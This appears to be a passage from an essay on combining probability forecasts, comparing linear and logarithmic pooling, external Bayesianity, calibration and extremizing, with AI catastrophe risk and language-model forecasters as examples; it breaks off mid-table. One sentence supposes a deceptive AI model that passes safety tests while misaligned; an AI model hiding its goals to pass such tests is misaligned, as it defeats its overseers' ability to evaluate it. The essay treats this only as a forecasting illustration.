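Jaime Sevilla at first accepted Mennen's example as a point against averaging log-odds, but later decided that a pooling rule need not give the same answer when people group outcomes together. Sevilla's *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* argues that Bayesian updating has the same problem. Suppose an expert reports how strongly some evidence supports each of A, B and C. To reduce this to a single number for A against "not A", a reader has to average the support for B and C, and the right average depends on how likely the reader thought each was beforehand.

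A commenter gave the example of a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and that lands heads. This is evidence against the coin being fair if the only alternative is a two-headed coin, but it proves the coin is fair if the only alternative is a two-tailed one. How strongly the toss supports "fair" therefore depends on what "not fair" consists of.

This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Mennen. A Bayesian who works through all three outcomes gets one probability for A, and dividing B further won't change it as long as the new probabilities are consistent with the original ones. A logarithmic pool can change with each further division if the experts disagree about the parts. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* leaves open which level of detail is right.

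Dietrich and List (2013) offer a way to choose which events to pool. They divide events into "basic" and "derivative" ones, pool people's probabilities for the basic events first, and use the results to constrain the probabilities of the derivative events. In an argument about AI risk, the basic events might be claims about how hard alignment is or how quickly AI will improve, and catastrophe would be derivative. Someone still has to decide which events are basic. The approach also gives little support to logarithmic pooling, since under several sets of assumptions it leads to linear pooling of the basic events.

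### The exception for exclusive models

The two sides mostly agree on how to average across scenarios. Sevilla favours averaging log-odds but makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, whose probabilities should be averaged directly. Sevilla's example is a person who forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, first assuming it will come from methods like those behind today's language models and then assuming it will come from emulated minds. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also favours log-odds for many purposes, called the linear average "exactly right" when exactly one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which, and contrasted this with the more usual situation, in which every estimate is some evidence about the answer.

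Sevilla also described the distinction using hedgehogs, who reason from one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Linear pooling suits hedgehogs, because each of their estimates is close to the output of a single scenario, while logarithmic pooling suits foxes, who have already allowed for other people's arguments. Many published estimates of AI risk come from people somewhere in between.

Vasco Grilo raised a similar difficulty about models. Their assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and Grilo asked how to decide in practice when they are exclusive enough to average the probabilities. Grilo added that a person's considered judgement is itself a kind of model, so models and opinions are not sharply distinct either. Sevilla tentatively suggested looking at where the estimates get their information. Linear pooling suits models that divide the world into exclusive possibilities, and logarithmic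 pooling suits forecasts that mix information from independent sources in ways nobody can trace.

One can split overlapping scenarios into combinations that exclude each other, as in the table of slow progress and easy alignment, and then average linearly. This is better than moving towards averaging log-odds as the overlap grows. It takes more work, because two overlapping scenarios become four combinations and ten could become more than a thousand, but the extra inputs are estimates the reader would otherwise make without noticing.

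Splitting doesn't help when the models are rival simplifications and none of them is exactly true. One commenter asked Sevilla how to combine extinction risk forecasts that came from fitting different probability distributions to the same data and differed by many orders of magnitude. The commenter had used the median, but Sevilla preferred the mean, arguing that most of the uncertainty was about whether the most extreme events are much more common than the milder models imply. Taking the mean treats the models as if one of them must be right. A more careful version would add a "none of these" scenario, but someone would then have to estimate the risk in a world that no model describes.

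## Combining forecasters who hold different evidence

Forecasters usually aren't mutually exclusive alternatives in the way that scenarios are. If one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and another at 40%, both may have reasoned well from different evidence. Someone who hears only the two numbers would want to know what a person with all of that evidence would conclude. The answer depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which can't be worked out from the numbers alone.

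### Evidence adds up in log-odds

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. To update on evidence $E$, multiply the odds of a hypothesis $H$ by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to anyone's log-odds, which moves a 1% estimate to 3.9% and a 90% estimate to 97.3%. A second piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its own likelihood ratio, provided the two pieces are independent both when $H$ is true and when it is false.

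A forecaster who starts at 50% has log-odds of zero, so their final log-odds are the sum of their evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) therefore describes logarithmic pooling as averaging the forecasters' evidence. This is much of the method's intuitive appeal, but Bayes' rule adds evidence rather than averaging it. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%. One finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves to 80%, while the other finds nothing. Someone with both forecasters' evidence would say 80%, but logarithmic pooling gives 66.7% and linear pooling gives 65%.

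### External Bayesianity

The best-known formal argument for logarithmic pooling is about evidence that everyone sees. Albert Madansky's 1964 memorandum *Externally Bayesian Groups* proposed that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, give the version for pooling: the group should reach the same probabilities whether its members pool before or after they update. Write $T$ for the pooling rule and $p^E$ for the result of updating $p$ on $E$. The rule is externally Bayesian if

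$$T(p_1^E, \dots, p_n^E) = T(p_1, \dots, p_n)^E$$

for all starting probabilities and all evidence whose likelihoods the members agree on.

Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether shared evidence is applied before or after the forecasts are pooled. The evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, and because the weights sum to 1, the weighted average rises by that amount too. Linear pooling can give different results. Suppose two equally weighted forecasters start at 50% and 10%, and both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Their probabilities rise to 80% and 30.8%, which average 55.4%. Pooling first gives 30%, which the same evidence raises to 63.2%.

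| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Linear pool | 55.4% | 63.2% |

With linear pooling, a panel that meets before a piece of news comes out can end up with a probability almost eight percentage points higher than if it had met afterwards.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved a result in the other direction. Each of $n$ people has a probability density $f_i$ for an unknown quantity $\theta$, and they all share the same likelihood for some data. Under certain regularity conditions, the only externally Bayesian formula is the logarithmic pool

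$$\frac{\prod_i f_i^{\,w_i}}{\int \prod_i f_i^{\,w_i}\, d\mu}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The denominator makes the result a proper density. For a yes-or-no event, the same formula amounts to averaging log-odds.

The result needs such conditions because many other rules are externally Bayesian for yes-or-no events. One is to take the median forecast, since if everyone's log-odds rise by 1.39, so does the median. Another is to take the highest forecast, though few people would recommend it. Even with more than two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can be externally Bayesian if its weights depend on how much the forecasters disagree, since shared evidence doesn't change the ratios between their odds. Neyman and Roughgarden call logarithmic pooling the most natural, but not the only, externally Bayesian method that preserves unanimity. External Bayesianity is therefore a good argument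 against linear pooling with fixed weights, but a weaker one for averaging log-odds.

External Bayesianity also applies only when forecasters agree on what the evidence means. Suppose a new AI model behaves well in every safety test. One forecaster thinks this is much more likely if alignment is easy, while another thinks a deceptive model would behave just as well, so their likelihood ratios differ. Pooling before they update could then give a different answer from pooling afterward, and external Bayesianity gives no basis for choosing between them.

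### Evidence about the forecasters

Mennen considers external Bayesianity undesirable in a rule that always gives forecasters equal weight. If two forecasters gave different probabilities to some evidence, seeing that evidence should change how much we trust each of them. A rule that keeps the weights equal doesn't use that information.

In the example, suppose the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if $H$ is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The forecaster who started at 50% gave the evidence a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. The one who started at 10% gave it 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. Multiplying their equal weights by these numbers and rescaling gives weights of 65.8% and 34.2%. The linear pool of their updated probabilities is now

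$$0.658 \times 80\% + 0.342 \times 30.8\% \approx 63.2\%$$

which matches the result of pooling first. This always works. Multiplying each weight by $p_i(E)$ turns the linear pool into

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(E)\, p_i(H\mid E)}{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(E)} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(H \text{ and } E)}{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(E)}$$

and the right-hand side is what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the linear pool itself. Reweighting has the opposite effect on logarithmic pooling. With the new weights, the logarithmic pool of the updated probabilities is 65.4%, which no longer matches the 57.1% from pooling first.

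So each rule is consistent if one handles its weights in the way that suits it. The reweighting is Bayes' rule applied to scenarios, and it makes sense if a weight is the probability that a forecaster's view is correct. If the weights only express general competence, such a large change is harder to justify. The first forecaster gained almost 16 points of weight from a single observation, only because they had started at 50% instead of 10%. Sevilla agreed that evidence about forecasters should change their weights, but doubted that pooling their probabilities provides such evidence.

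With a long track record, people can learn the weights from past scores. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, show that this is risky for logarithmic pooling under the log score. Suppose two forecasters have equal weight, and on the first of 100 questions one gives a probability of $e^{-100}$ and the other 50% to an event that then happens. The pool's loss on that question is about 50. If the second forecaster is perfect from then on, no later choice of weights can make up for that loss. But if the forecasters are calibrated, such misses are rare enough for an algorithm to learn good weights. Its total excess loss over the best fixed weights grows more slowly than the number of questions, so the average excess per question shrinks towards zero.

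### The scoring rule behind each pool

Another argument requires no assumptions about the forecasters' evidence. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could pick a forecaster at random and repeat their number. Neyman and Roughgarden look for the single forecast that guarantees the largest improvement over this strategy, whatever the outcome. It is the linear pool under the Brier score and the logarithmic pool under the log score.

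Eric Neyman illustrates this with two forecasts, 10% and 50%. Choosing between them at random gives an average Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. The linear pool, 30%, scores 0.49 and 0.09, an improvement of 0.04 in both cases. Under the log score, the random choice averages 1.50 and 0.40. The logarithmic pool, 25%, scores 1.39 and 0.29, an improvement of about 0.11 in both cases. The table also shows each pool under the other scoring rule, and positive numbers are improvements.

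| Forecast and score | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, Brier score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic pool, Brier score | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Linear pool, log score | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic pool, log score | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The logarithmic pool can therefore have a worse Brier score than a random pick. The linear pool improves the log score either way, but the guaranteed improvement is only 0.04 instead of 0.11.

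The proof for yes-or-no events is short. Let $D(p)$ be how much worse a forecast of $p$ scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. For the Brier score,

$$D(p) = (1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$$

and for the log score,

$$D(p) = -\ln p + \ln(1-p) = -\operatorname{logit}(p)$$

Raising the pooled forecast $P$ improves its score if the event happens and worsens it if it doesn't. The guaranteed improvement over the forecasters' weighted average score is therefore largest when the improvement is the same in both cases. This means that $D(P) = \sum_i w_i D(p_i)$, where $D(p)$ is the score of a forecast $p$ if the event happens minus its score if it doesn't. Solving for $P$ amounts to taking the weighted average of the probabilities under the Brier score, and of the log-odds under the log score. The guaranteed improvement is positive unless all forecasters with nonzero weight agree.

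Neyman and Roughgarden also interpret the result as a compromise. The pooled forecast is the value of the true probability at which a randomly chosen forecaster's average loss from reporting their own number would be smallest. This is a good property for a compromise, but it doesn't establish what the combined evidence supports.

Neyman expected logarithmic pooling to do better in practice under both the Brier score and the log score, though this needs testing on real forecasts. Neyman therefore warned against choosing a pool just to match the score that someone else will use for grading, but thought that the reasons for choosing a scoring rule are also reasons for choosing a pool. Someone who thinks the difference between 0.01% and 1% is important should prefer the log score and logarithmic pooling, which gives about 1% and 9%, respectively, when each is pooled with a forecast of 50%. The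 Brier score and linear pooling might as well be used by someone who thinks both probabilities are practically zero.

### When the answer lies outside the range

Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe. Both move to 75%. Their combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, so someone with all of it would say 90%. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 75%, because averaging two identical numbers returns the same number. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the opposite example, in which two forecasters at 25% should combine to 10%, and accepts that averaging probabilities is wrong there too.

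The right answer also depends on where the forecasters started. If both began with the same prior and then saw independent evidence, the combined odds are the product of their odds divided by the prior odds:

$$\text{combined odds} = \frac{\text{odds}_1 \times \text{odds}_2}{\text{prior odds}}$$

The table applies this to two forecasters who both say 25%.

| Shared prior | Combined probability |
|---|---|
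| 1% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% |

Two estimates of 25% can therefore combine to almost any probability, depending on the prior. If human extinction seemed 1% likely before anyone looked at the arguments, two people who independently reached 25% have each found strong evidence for it. If it seemed 50% likely, they have each found evidence against it. Extremizing, which the next section covers, is based on the idea of pushing the pooled probability away from the prior.

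A commenter on the essay objected that the prior is sometimes irrelevant. If two people each draw a large sample from an urn and find that about 25% of the balls are black, both will estimate 25% whatever their priors, and their combined estimate should also be 25%. Mennen replied that this evidence is not independent in the required sense, because both people can predict that their samples will have roughly the same proportion of black balls, even though neither knows what it will be.

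Pettigrew and Weisberg work through a case of this kind. Two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's possible biases. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in 100 different tosses. If they pool their probabilities for each possible bias logarithmically, the result is the same as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, which is the right proportion but only half the data. The linear pool instead has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, although the combined data suggest that the coin is close to fair. The linear pool gives a probability of about 49% that the coin's chance of heads is above 60%, compared with about 2% for the logarithmic pool and about 0.2% for the full data.

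With three outcomes, the logarithmic pool can give one of them a higher probability than any forecaster did, as it did for the 2040s in an earlier example. Sometimes the combined evidence supports this. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, one forecaster has nearly ruled out the first outcome and gives the three 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other has nearly ruled out the second and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it 49.98%. If the forecasters started with equal probabilities for all three outcomes and found independent evidence, the third outcome's probability given all their evidence would be 99.8%, so logarithmic pooling again moves in the right direction but not far enough.

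### Evidence that is worth more together

Even the formula for independent evidence can fail. The philosopher Toby Ord gave an example in which players A, B and C are dealt a Jack, a Queen and a King, one card each. Each player sees only their own card, and the highest card wins. A says that C has a 50% chance of winning, which reveals that A doesn't have the King, since otherwise A would say 0%. B also says 50%, so B doesn't have it either. C must therefore have the King and has a 100% chance of winning.

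Every kind of average gives 50%. The formula for independent evidence, with a prior of one third, gives only 66.7%. The formula fails because the two players' evidence is connected. If C were not going to win, either A or B would have the King, so they could not both say 50%.

Sevilla replied that this dependence between the players' beliefs is unusual, and later pointed to a condition that excludes it. The condition is *weak substitutes*, which means roughly that each additional person's evidence is worth less the more evidence one already has. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, use a version based on squared error. Let $v(A)$ be how much the evidence held by a group $A$ reduces the expected squared error, compared with knowing only the prior. Weak substitutes holds if, for every group $A$ contained in a larger group $B$ and every forecaster $i$,

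$$v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A) \;\ge\; v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)$$

The card game violates this. Before anyone looks at a card, the expected squared error is 2/9. Seeing A's card alone reduces it by 1/18. Seeing B's card as well removes the remaining 3/18, so the second card reduces the error three times as much as the first.

Similar cases could arise with AI. Suppose catastrophe happens if and only if a developer deploys a certain system and that system is misaligned. Each has an independent 10% chance, so the prior is 1%. One forecaster learns that the developer will deploy the system, and another learns that it is misaligned. Both say 10%, but their combined evidence makes catastrophe certain. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 10%, and the formula for independent evidence gives 55%. When a disaster requires several things to go wrong and different specialists know about each one, their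 combined evidence can raise the probability more than their separate forecasts suggest.

The weak substitutes condition also doesn't guarantee that pooling works well. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, under this condition, trusting one of $k$ forecasters at random captures at least $1/k$ of the improvement available from all the evidence. But in some cases that satisfy the condition, no pooling rule can do better. Suppose that half the time two forecasters both know the answer, and half the time each holds half of a secret code that reveals the answer only when the halves are combined. On average, the second forecaster's evidence is worth exactly as much as the first's, so the condition holds. But someone who hears only their forecasts learns nothing when the code is split.

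The paper therefore uses a stronger condition, *projective substitutes*, which requires that making one forecaster's evidence public never makes any group worse at predicting what another group believes. Under this condition, a simple average of two forecasts captures at least 70.6% of the available improvement, compared with 50% for choosing one forecast at random, and no rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more. With five forecasters, the average guarantees 33.6% and a random choice 20%. These results are for linear averages and squared error, so they support averaging in general but don't favour logarithmic pooling.

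### Forecasters watching the same process

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated a case where forecasters share most of their evidence. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves at random as news arrives, without any predictable trend. At the end, the event happens with whatever probability has been reached. Each forecaster looks once, at a random time they don't know, and reports the probability they see. They are all calibrated, but those who look later know more.

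Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and its lead grew as the process became more volatile. A process that starts at 50% takes time to get close to 0% or 100%, so an extreme forecast probably came from someone who observed it late. Logarithmic pooling did better because it gives such forecasts more influence. If one forecaster says 50% and another says 0.1%, the second probably has all of the first one's evidence and more, so the best answer is close to 0.1%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 3%, and linear pooling gives about 25%.

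Mennen first suspected that the simulated forecasters were overconfident, but withdrew the objection after the commenter explained the model, and accepted that log-odds pooling had performed better for good reasons. The commenter thought that theoretical models like this one were only weak evidence about which rule to use, and that people should settle the question with data.

The comparison depends heavily on the starting probability. Suppose instead that the probability starts at 0.01%, and that news later raises it to 10% once in a thousand cases and otherwise reduces it to zero. If one forecaster says 0.01% and another says 10%, the second has seen the news, and the right answer is 10%. The more extreme forecast, 0.01%, now comes from the less informed forecaster. The linear pool is about 5% and the logarithmic pool about 0.3%. If one forecaster always forecasts before the news and the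 other after it, the linear pool also has the better average log score over many cases.

Sevilla's rule of thumb, to use logarithmic pooling for foxes and linear pooling for hedgehogs, fits the first version of the simulation. Foxes who have read each other's arguments share much of their evidence, so adding up their log-odds would count that evidence several times. Averaging the log-odds avoids this. People who forecast AI catastrophe have also read many of the same arguments, but they start from different priors, so the more extreme of two forecasts isn't necessarily the better informed one.

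## Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

The average of several calibrated forecasts can itself be uncalibrated. If the forecasters sometimes disagree, their average (the linear pool) tends to stay too close to the base rate, which is how often such events happen overall. This is a reason to correct the linear pool rather than to use logarithmic pooling instead.

### An informed and an uninformed forecaster

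Suppose two people forecast a long series of yes-or-no events, half of which happen. One knows nothing about the individual events and always says 50%. The other is well informed and says 99% half the time and 1% the other half. Both are calibrated, because half of all the events happen, and so do 99% of the events that the informed forecaster puts at 99%.

When the informed forecaster says 99%, the linear pool is 74.5% and the logarithmic pool is 90.9%. The right answer is 99%, because the other forecast contains no information. The table shows the average scores over the whole series (lower is better).

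| | Forecast when the informed person says 99% | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 74.5% | 0.070 | 0.31 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90.9% | 0.017 | 0.12 |
| Informed forecaster alone | 99% | 0.010 | 0.06 |

Neyman and Roughgarden use a similar pair of forecasts, 99.9% and 50%, to argue that logarithmic pooling suits calibrated forecasters, whose extreme probabilities reflect strong evidence.

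The argument fails if the confident forecaster is overconfident. If events they put at 99% happened only 74.5% of the time, and those they put at 1% happened 25.5% of the time, the linear pool would be exactly right. It would have a better log score than the logarithmic pool as long as the confident forecaster was on the right side of 50% less than about 84% of the time. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work by Hora showing that linear pooling can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident.

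### The theorem

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that the linear pool's failure in this example is general. Three conditions are enough:

1. Each forecaster is calibrated.
2. The weights are fixed before anyone sees the forecasts.
3. At least two forecasters with positive weight sometimes give different probabilities.

The linear pool is then uncalibrated. It also lacks sharpness, which means that its forecasts vary too little from one question to the next.

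A short proof compares two averages. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let $X_i$ be forecaster $i$'s probability, and let $L = \sum_i w_i X_i$ be the linear pool. Write $E$ for the average over many questions. When a calibrated forecaster says $x$, the average of $Y$ is also $x$, so $E[Y X_i] = E[X_i^2]$. Taking the weighted sum over forecasters gives

$$E[YL] = \sum_i w_i\,E[X_i^2]$$

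If the pool were calibrated too, $E[YL]$ would also equal $E[L^2]$. But

$$\sum_i w_i X_i^2 - L^2 = \sum_i w_i (X_i - L)^2$$

and the right-hand side is positive whenever forecasters with positive weight disagree. The two averages therefore differ, and the pool can't be calibrated.

The same algebra gives the direction of the error. In a straight-line fit of outcomes against pooled forecasts, the slope is

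$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(L)} > 1$$

For every percentage point the pool moves away from the base rate, the true frequency moves more than one point on average. In the example, the pool moves 24.5 points from the base rate of 50% and the frequency moves 49, so the slope is 2.

The size of the correction depends on how much the forecasts overlap. For $n$ equally weighted forecasters whose forecasts have the same variance and a correlation of $r$ between each pair, the slope is

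$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With ten forecasters, the correction factor is 1.82 if the correlation is 0.5 but only 1.10 if it is 0.9. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, explains that an average gives full weight to what everyone knows but dilutes what only one person knows. Averages therefore work well when people all look at the same thing, as when 787 fairgoers guessed an ox's weight and their average was within a pound of the truth. The average forecast of an AI risk panel whose members have all read the same arguments may likewise need little correction.

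The theorem is about averages over many questions, so it doesn't make every pooled forecast too cautious. Suppose two people start from a 10% base rate, and independent evidence moves one to 2% and the other to 40%. Their combined evidence supports 10.9%, but the linear pool is 21%, which is too far from the base rate. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* calls moving the pool back toward the base rate "antiextremizing". The paper's method did this in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and the correction was needed more often when the forecasts lay on both sides of the base rate.

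### Whether logarithmic pooling has the same problem

Satopää proved a broader result that also covers logarithmic pooling. When calibrated forecasters have finite information and sometimes disagree, any rule that always gives an answer strictly between their lowest and highest forecasts when they disagree fails to make full use of those forecasts. Averaging log-odds is such a rule as long as nobody says 0% or 100%.

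A forecast can waste information and still be calibrated, however, and the proof for linear pooling doesn't apply to logarithmic pooling. An example from Satopää's paper shows that a logarithmic pool of calibrated forecasts can even be perfect. Two people forecast whether the roll of a fair die is even. Ann learns only whether the roll is a 1, and Bob learns only whether it is a 6.

| Roll | Ann | Bob | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Right answer |
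|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 to 5 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The logarithmic pool's veto does no harm here, because anyone who claims certainty really is certain.

### Extremizing

Extremizing usually means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor $d$ greater than 1:

$$\operatorname{logit}(P_{\text{new}}) = d\,\operatorname{logit}(P)$$

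In the example of the informed and uninformed forecasters, multiplying the log odds by 2 raises the logarithmic pool from 90.9% to 99%. The linear pool's log odds must be multiplied by about 4.3 to reach 99%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that extremizing is needed because of random error and missing information. Random error matters because the probability scale is compressed near 0% and 100%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, but one forecaster's log-odds are 2 too high and another's 2 too low. Their forecasts are 99.3% and 72.0%, which average 85.6%. Averaging the log-odds cancels the errors, so the logarithmic pool is 95%.

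Missing information makes both pools too cautious. A sensible forecaster stays closer to the base rate to allow for what they don't know, but others in the group may know it. Averaging the forecasts keeps each member's allowance, even though the group as a whole knows more than any one member. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, argue that differences in what people know are often a more important source of disagreement than error. If so, averaging log-odds deals with the effect of error but not with the larger effect of missing information.

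The right extremizing factor for a logarithmic pool also depends on how accurately people report their evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that if two forecasters with independent evidence and a 50% prior both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor of $k$, the right extremizing factor is exactly $2/k$. Two accurate forecasters therefore need a factor of 2, while two who double their log-odds need a factor of 1, which gives the ordinary logarithmic pool.

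The formula above pushes probabilities away from 50%, but the theorem concerns distance from the base rate. Satopää and Ungar (2015) accordingly define extremizing as moving the average away from the "marginal mean", which for a yes-or-no event is the base rate. Moving away from a base rate $b$ in log-odds gives

$$\operatorname{logit}(P_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{logit}(b) + d\,\bigl(\operatorname{logit}(P) - \operatorname{logit}(b)\bigr)$$

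For AI risk, the choice of prior can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose a panel's pooled probability of catastrophe is 15%. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 2 lowers it to 3.0%. But if the panel started from a prior of 5%, its evidence has raised the estimate, and extremizing away from 5% by the same factor raises it further, to 37%. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to supply a base rate, so anyone who extremizes such an estimate has to justify a prior first.

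### A factor of about 1.73

Neyman and Roughgarden derive a factor for someone who knows the prior but not how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They again assume projective substitutes, the stronger of the two conditions in the previous section. Their rule moves the ordinary average away from the prior $\mu$:

$$P = \mu + d\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i - \mu\right), \qquad d = \frac{k\left(\sqrt{3k^2-3k+1}-2\right)}{k^2-k-1}$$

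The value of $d$ is about 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five, and 1.62 for ten. It approaches $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters $k$ grows. A large panel with a prior of 5% and an average forecast of 15% would therefore report about 22%.

The best factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. It is 1 if they all have the same evidence, and it can be as high as $k$ if each has a separate, independent piece of the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate partial overlap with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see a different toss, and anyone who sees heads puts the chance of heads on another toss at 2/3. If both see heads, the chance given both tosses is 3/4, which corresponds to a factor of 1.5.

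Even in the worst case the condition allows, the rule with two forecasters achieves at least 76.0% of the reduction in squared error, relative to the prior, that all their evidence would make possible. The plain average guarantees 70.6%. With five forecasters, the guarantees are 41.2% for the rule and 33.6% for the average. For a large panel of $k$ forecasters, they are about $2.6/k$ and $1.87/k$, so with 100 forecasters the rule guarantees only 2.6% of the possible improvement. The rule may perform much better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that 1.73 is the best factor for any particular panel.

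Neyman and Roughgarden proved this for estimates of numerical quantities. The rule can give impossible answers when applied to probabilities, such as 128% for a large panel with a prior of 50% and an average forecast of 95%. Some forecasters avoid this by applying the factor to the average of the log-odds instead, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

### Repairing the linear pool directly

Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy is to keep the linear pool and pass it through an adjustable curve. Their beta-transformed linear pool is

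$$P = B_{\alpha,\beta}\left(\sum_i w_i\,p_i\right)$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. When $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the curve is a straight line and the result is the ordinary linear pool. When both are 2, the formula becomes $3L^2 - 2L^3$, where $L$ is the linear pool. This raises 60% to 64.8% and 90% to 97.2%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

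Equal parameters above 1 push the pool away from 50%, and equal parameters below 1 pull it toward 50%, which suits overconfident forecasters. Unequal parameters can shift the whole curve up or down when the base rate isn't 50%. In the example of the informed and uninformed forecasters, setting both parameters to 10 turns 74.5% into 99.0% and 25.5% into 1.0%, which removes nearly all of the linear pool's error.

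This method also avoids the logarithmic pool's veto, in which a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. If nine people say 50% and a tenth says 0%, the linear pool is 45%, and the curve with both parameters at 2 lowers it to 42.5%.

The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the parameters, usually by fitting them to past questions. There is no set of resolved questions about AI catastrophe, so the parameters would have to come from forecasts on other subjects, where people may have been more or less overconfident than they are about AI.

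### Comparing the two rules fairly

These results make it harder to test linear against logarithmic pooling. If a group's average is too cautious, almost any rule that gives somewhat more extreme answers will score better. Logarithmic pools are usually more extreme because of the curvature of the log-odds function, so they could score better for that reason alone. With the informed and uninformed forecasters, for example, the logarithmic pool scores much better at first, but both pools reach 99% after suitable extremizing.

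A fair test therefore recalibrates both rules before comparing them. It also fits the corrections on one set of questions and scores them on another, since an adjustable factor can almost always improve the scores on the questions used to choose it. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this kind of design in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, with 70 language-model forecasters. They learn the coefficients for linear and log-odds pooling from separate training data, and the coefficients can change each pool's overall scale as well as the models' relative weights.

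Recalibration doesn't make linear and logarithmic pooling equivalent. The linear pool of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, the same as the linear pool of two forecasts of 74.5%, so any curve applied to it afterwards must give both pairs the same final probability. The logarithmic pool is 90.9% for the first pair and 74.5% for the second. If events with forecasts like the first pair happen more often than events with forecasts like the second, logarithmic pooling has an advantage that recalibrating the linear pool can't remove. If they don't, its advantage in an ordinary test may come only from being more extreme.

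### Why this doesn't apply to exclusive scenarios

None of this is a reason to use logarithmic pooling or to extremize when averaging across scenarios. The two probabilities in the running example, 99.9% and 5%, are conditional on their scenarios, so they aren't calibrated forecasts of catastrophe. Catastrophe happens in 90.4% of draws, so someone who forecast 99.9% before every draw would be badly overconfident, and someone who always forecast 5% would be even further off.

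The theorem's conditions can't hold here. A person who gives the same probability every time is calibrated only if that probability equals the base rate, so two people who give different fixed probabilities can't both be calibrated. The linear pool is 90.4% before every draw and perfectly calibrated. Extremizing its log-odds by a factor of 1.73 would raise it to 98.0% and cut the stated chance of avoiding catastrophe from 9.6% to 2.0% without any new information.

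Extremizing can still be appropriate for the scenario weights. If two people each move from 50% to 75% on the grim scenario because of independent evidence, averaging their weights gives 75%, although their combined evidence supports 90%, as in the earlier example. The linear pool across the two scenarios is 76.2% with a 75% weight and 90.4% with a 90% weight. The correction belongs in the weight because averaging the two people's weights did not fully combine their evidence, and the average across scenarios needs no further adjustment once the weight is right.

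## What scored forecasts show

Neither method scores better in every test on resolved questions. Logarithmic pooling beat linear pooling in the best-known tests on human forecasters. In tests on language models, results range from a slight lead for logarithmic pooling to a clear lead for linear pooling. Much of this variation probably depends on whether the forecasters were too cautious or too confident, because logarithmic pooling usually gives the more extreme probability.

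### Language-model forecasters

Language models are convenient for testing pooling rules because they answer hundreds of questions cheaply. In the largest comparison, Peng and colleagues used forecasts by 70 models on questions from *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that collects questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public data before anyone knows the answers. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group they identified the model with the best Brier score, then pooled every pair of weaker models to see whether the pair could match it. The table shows how often the 1,121 pairs succeeded.

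| Pool of two weaker models | Matched or beat the strongest model | Came within 5% of its score | Matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
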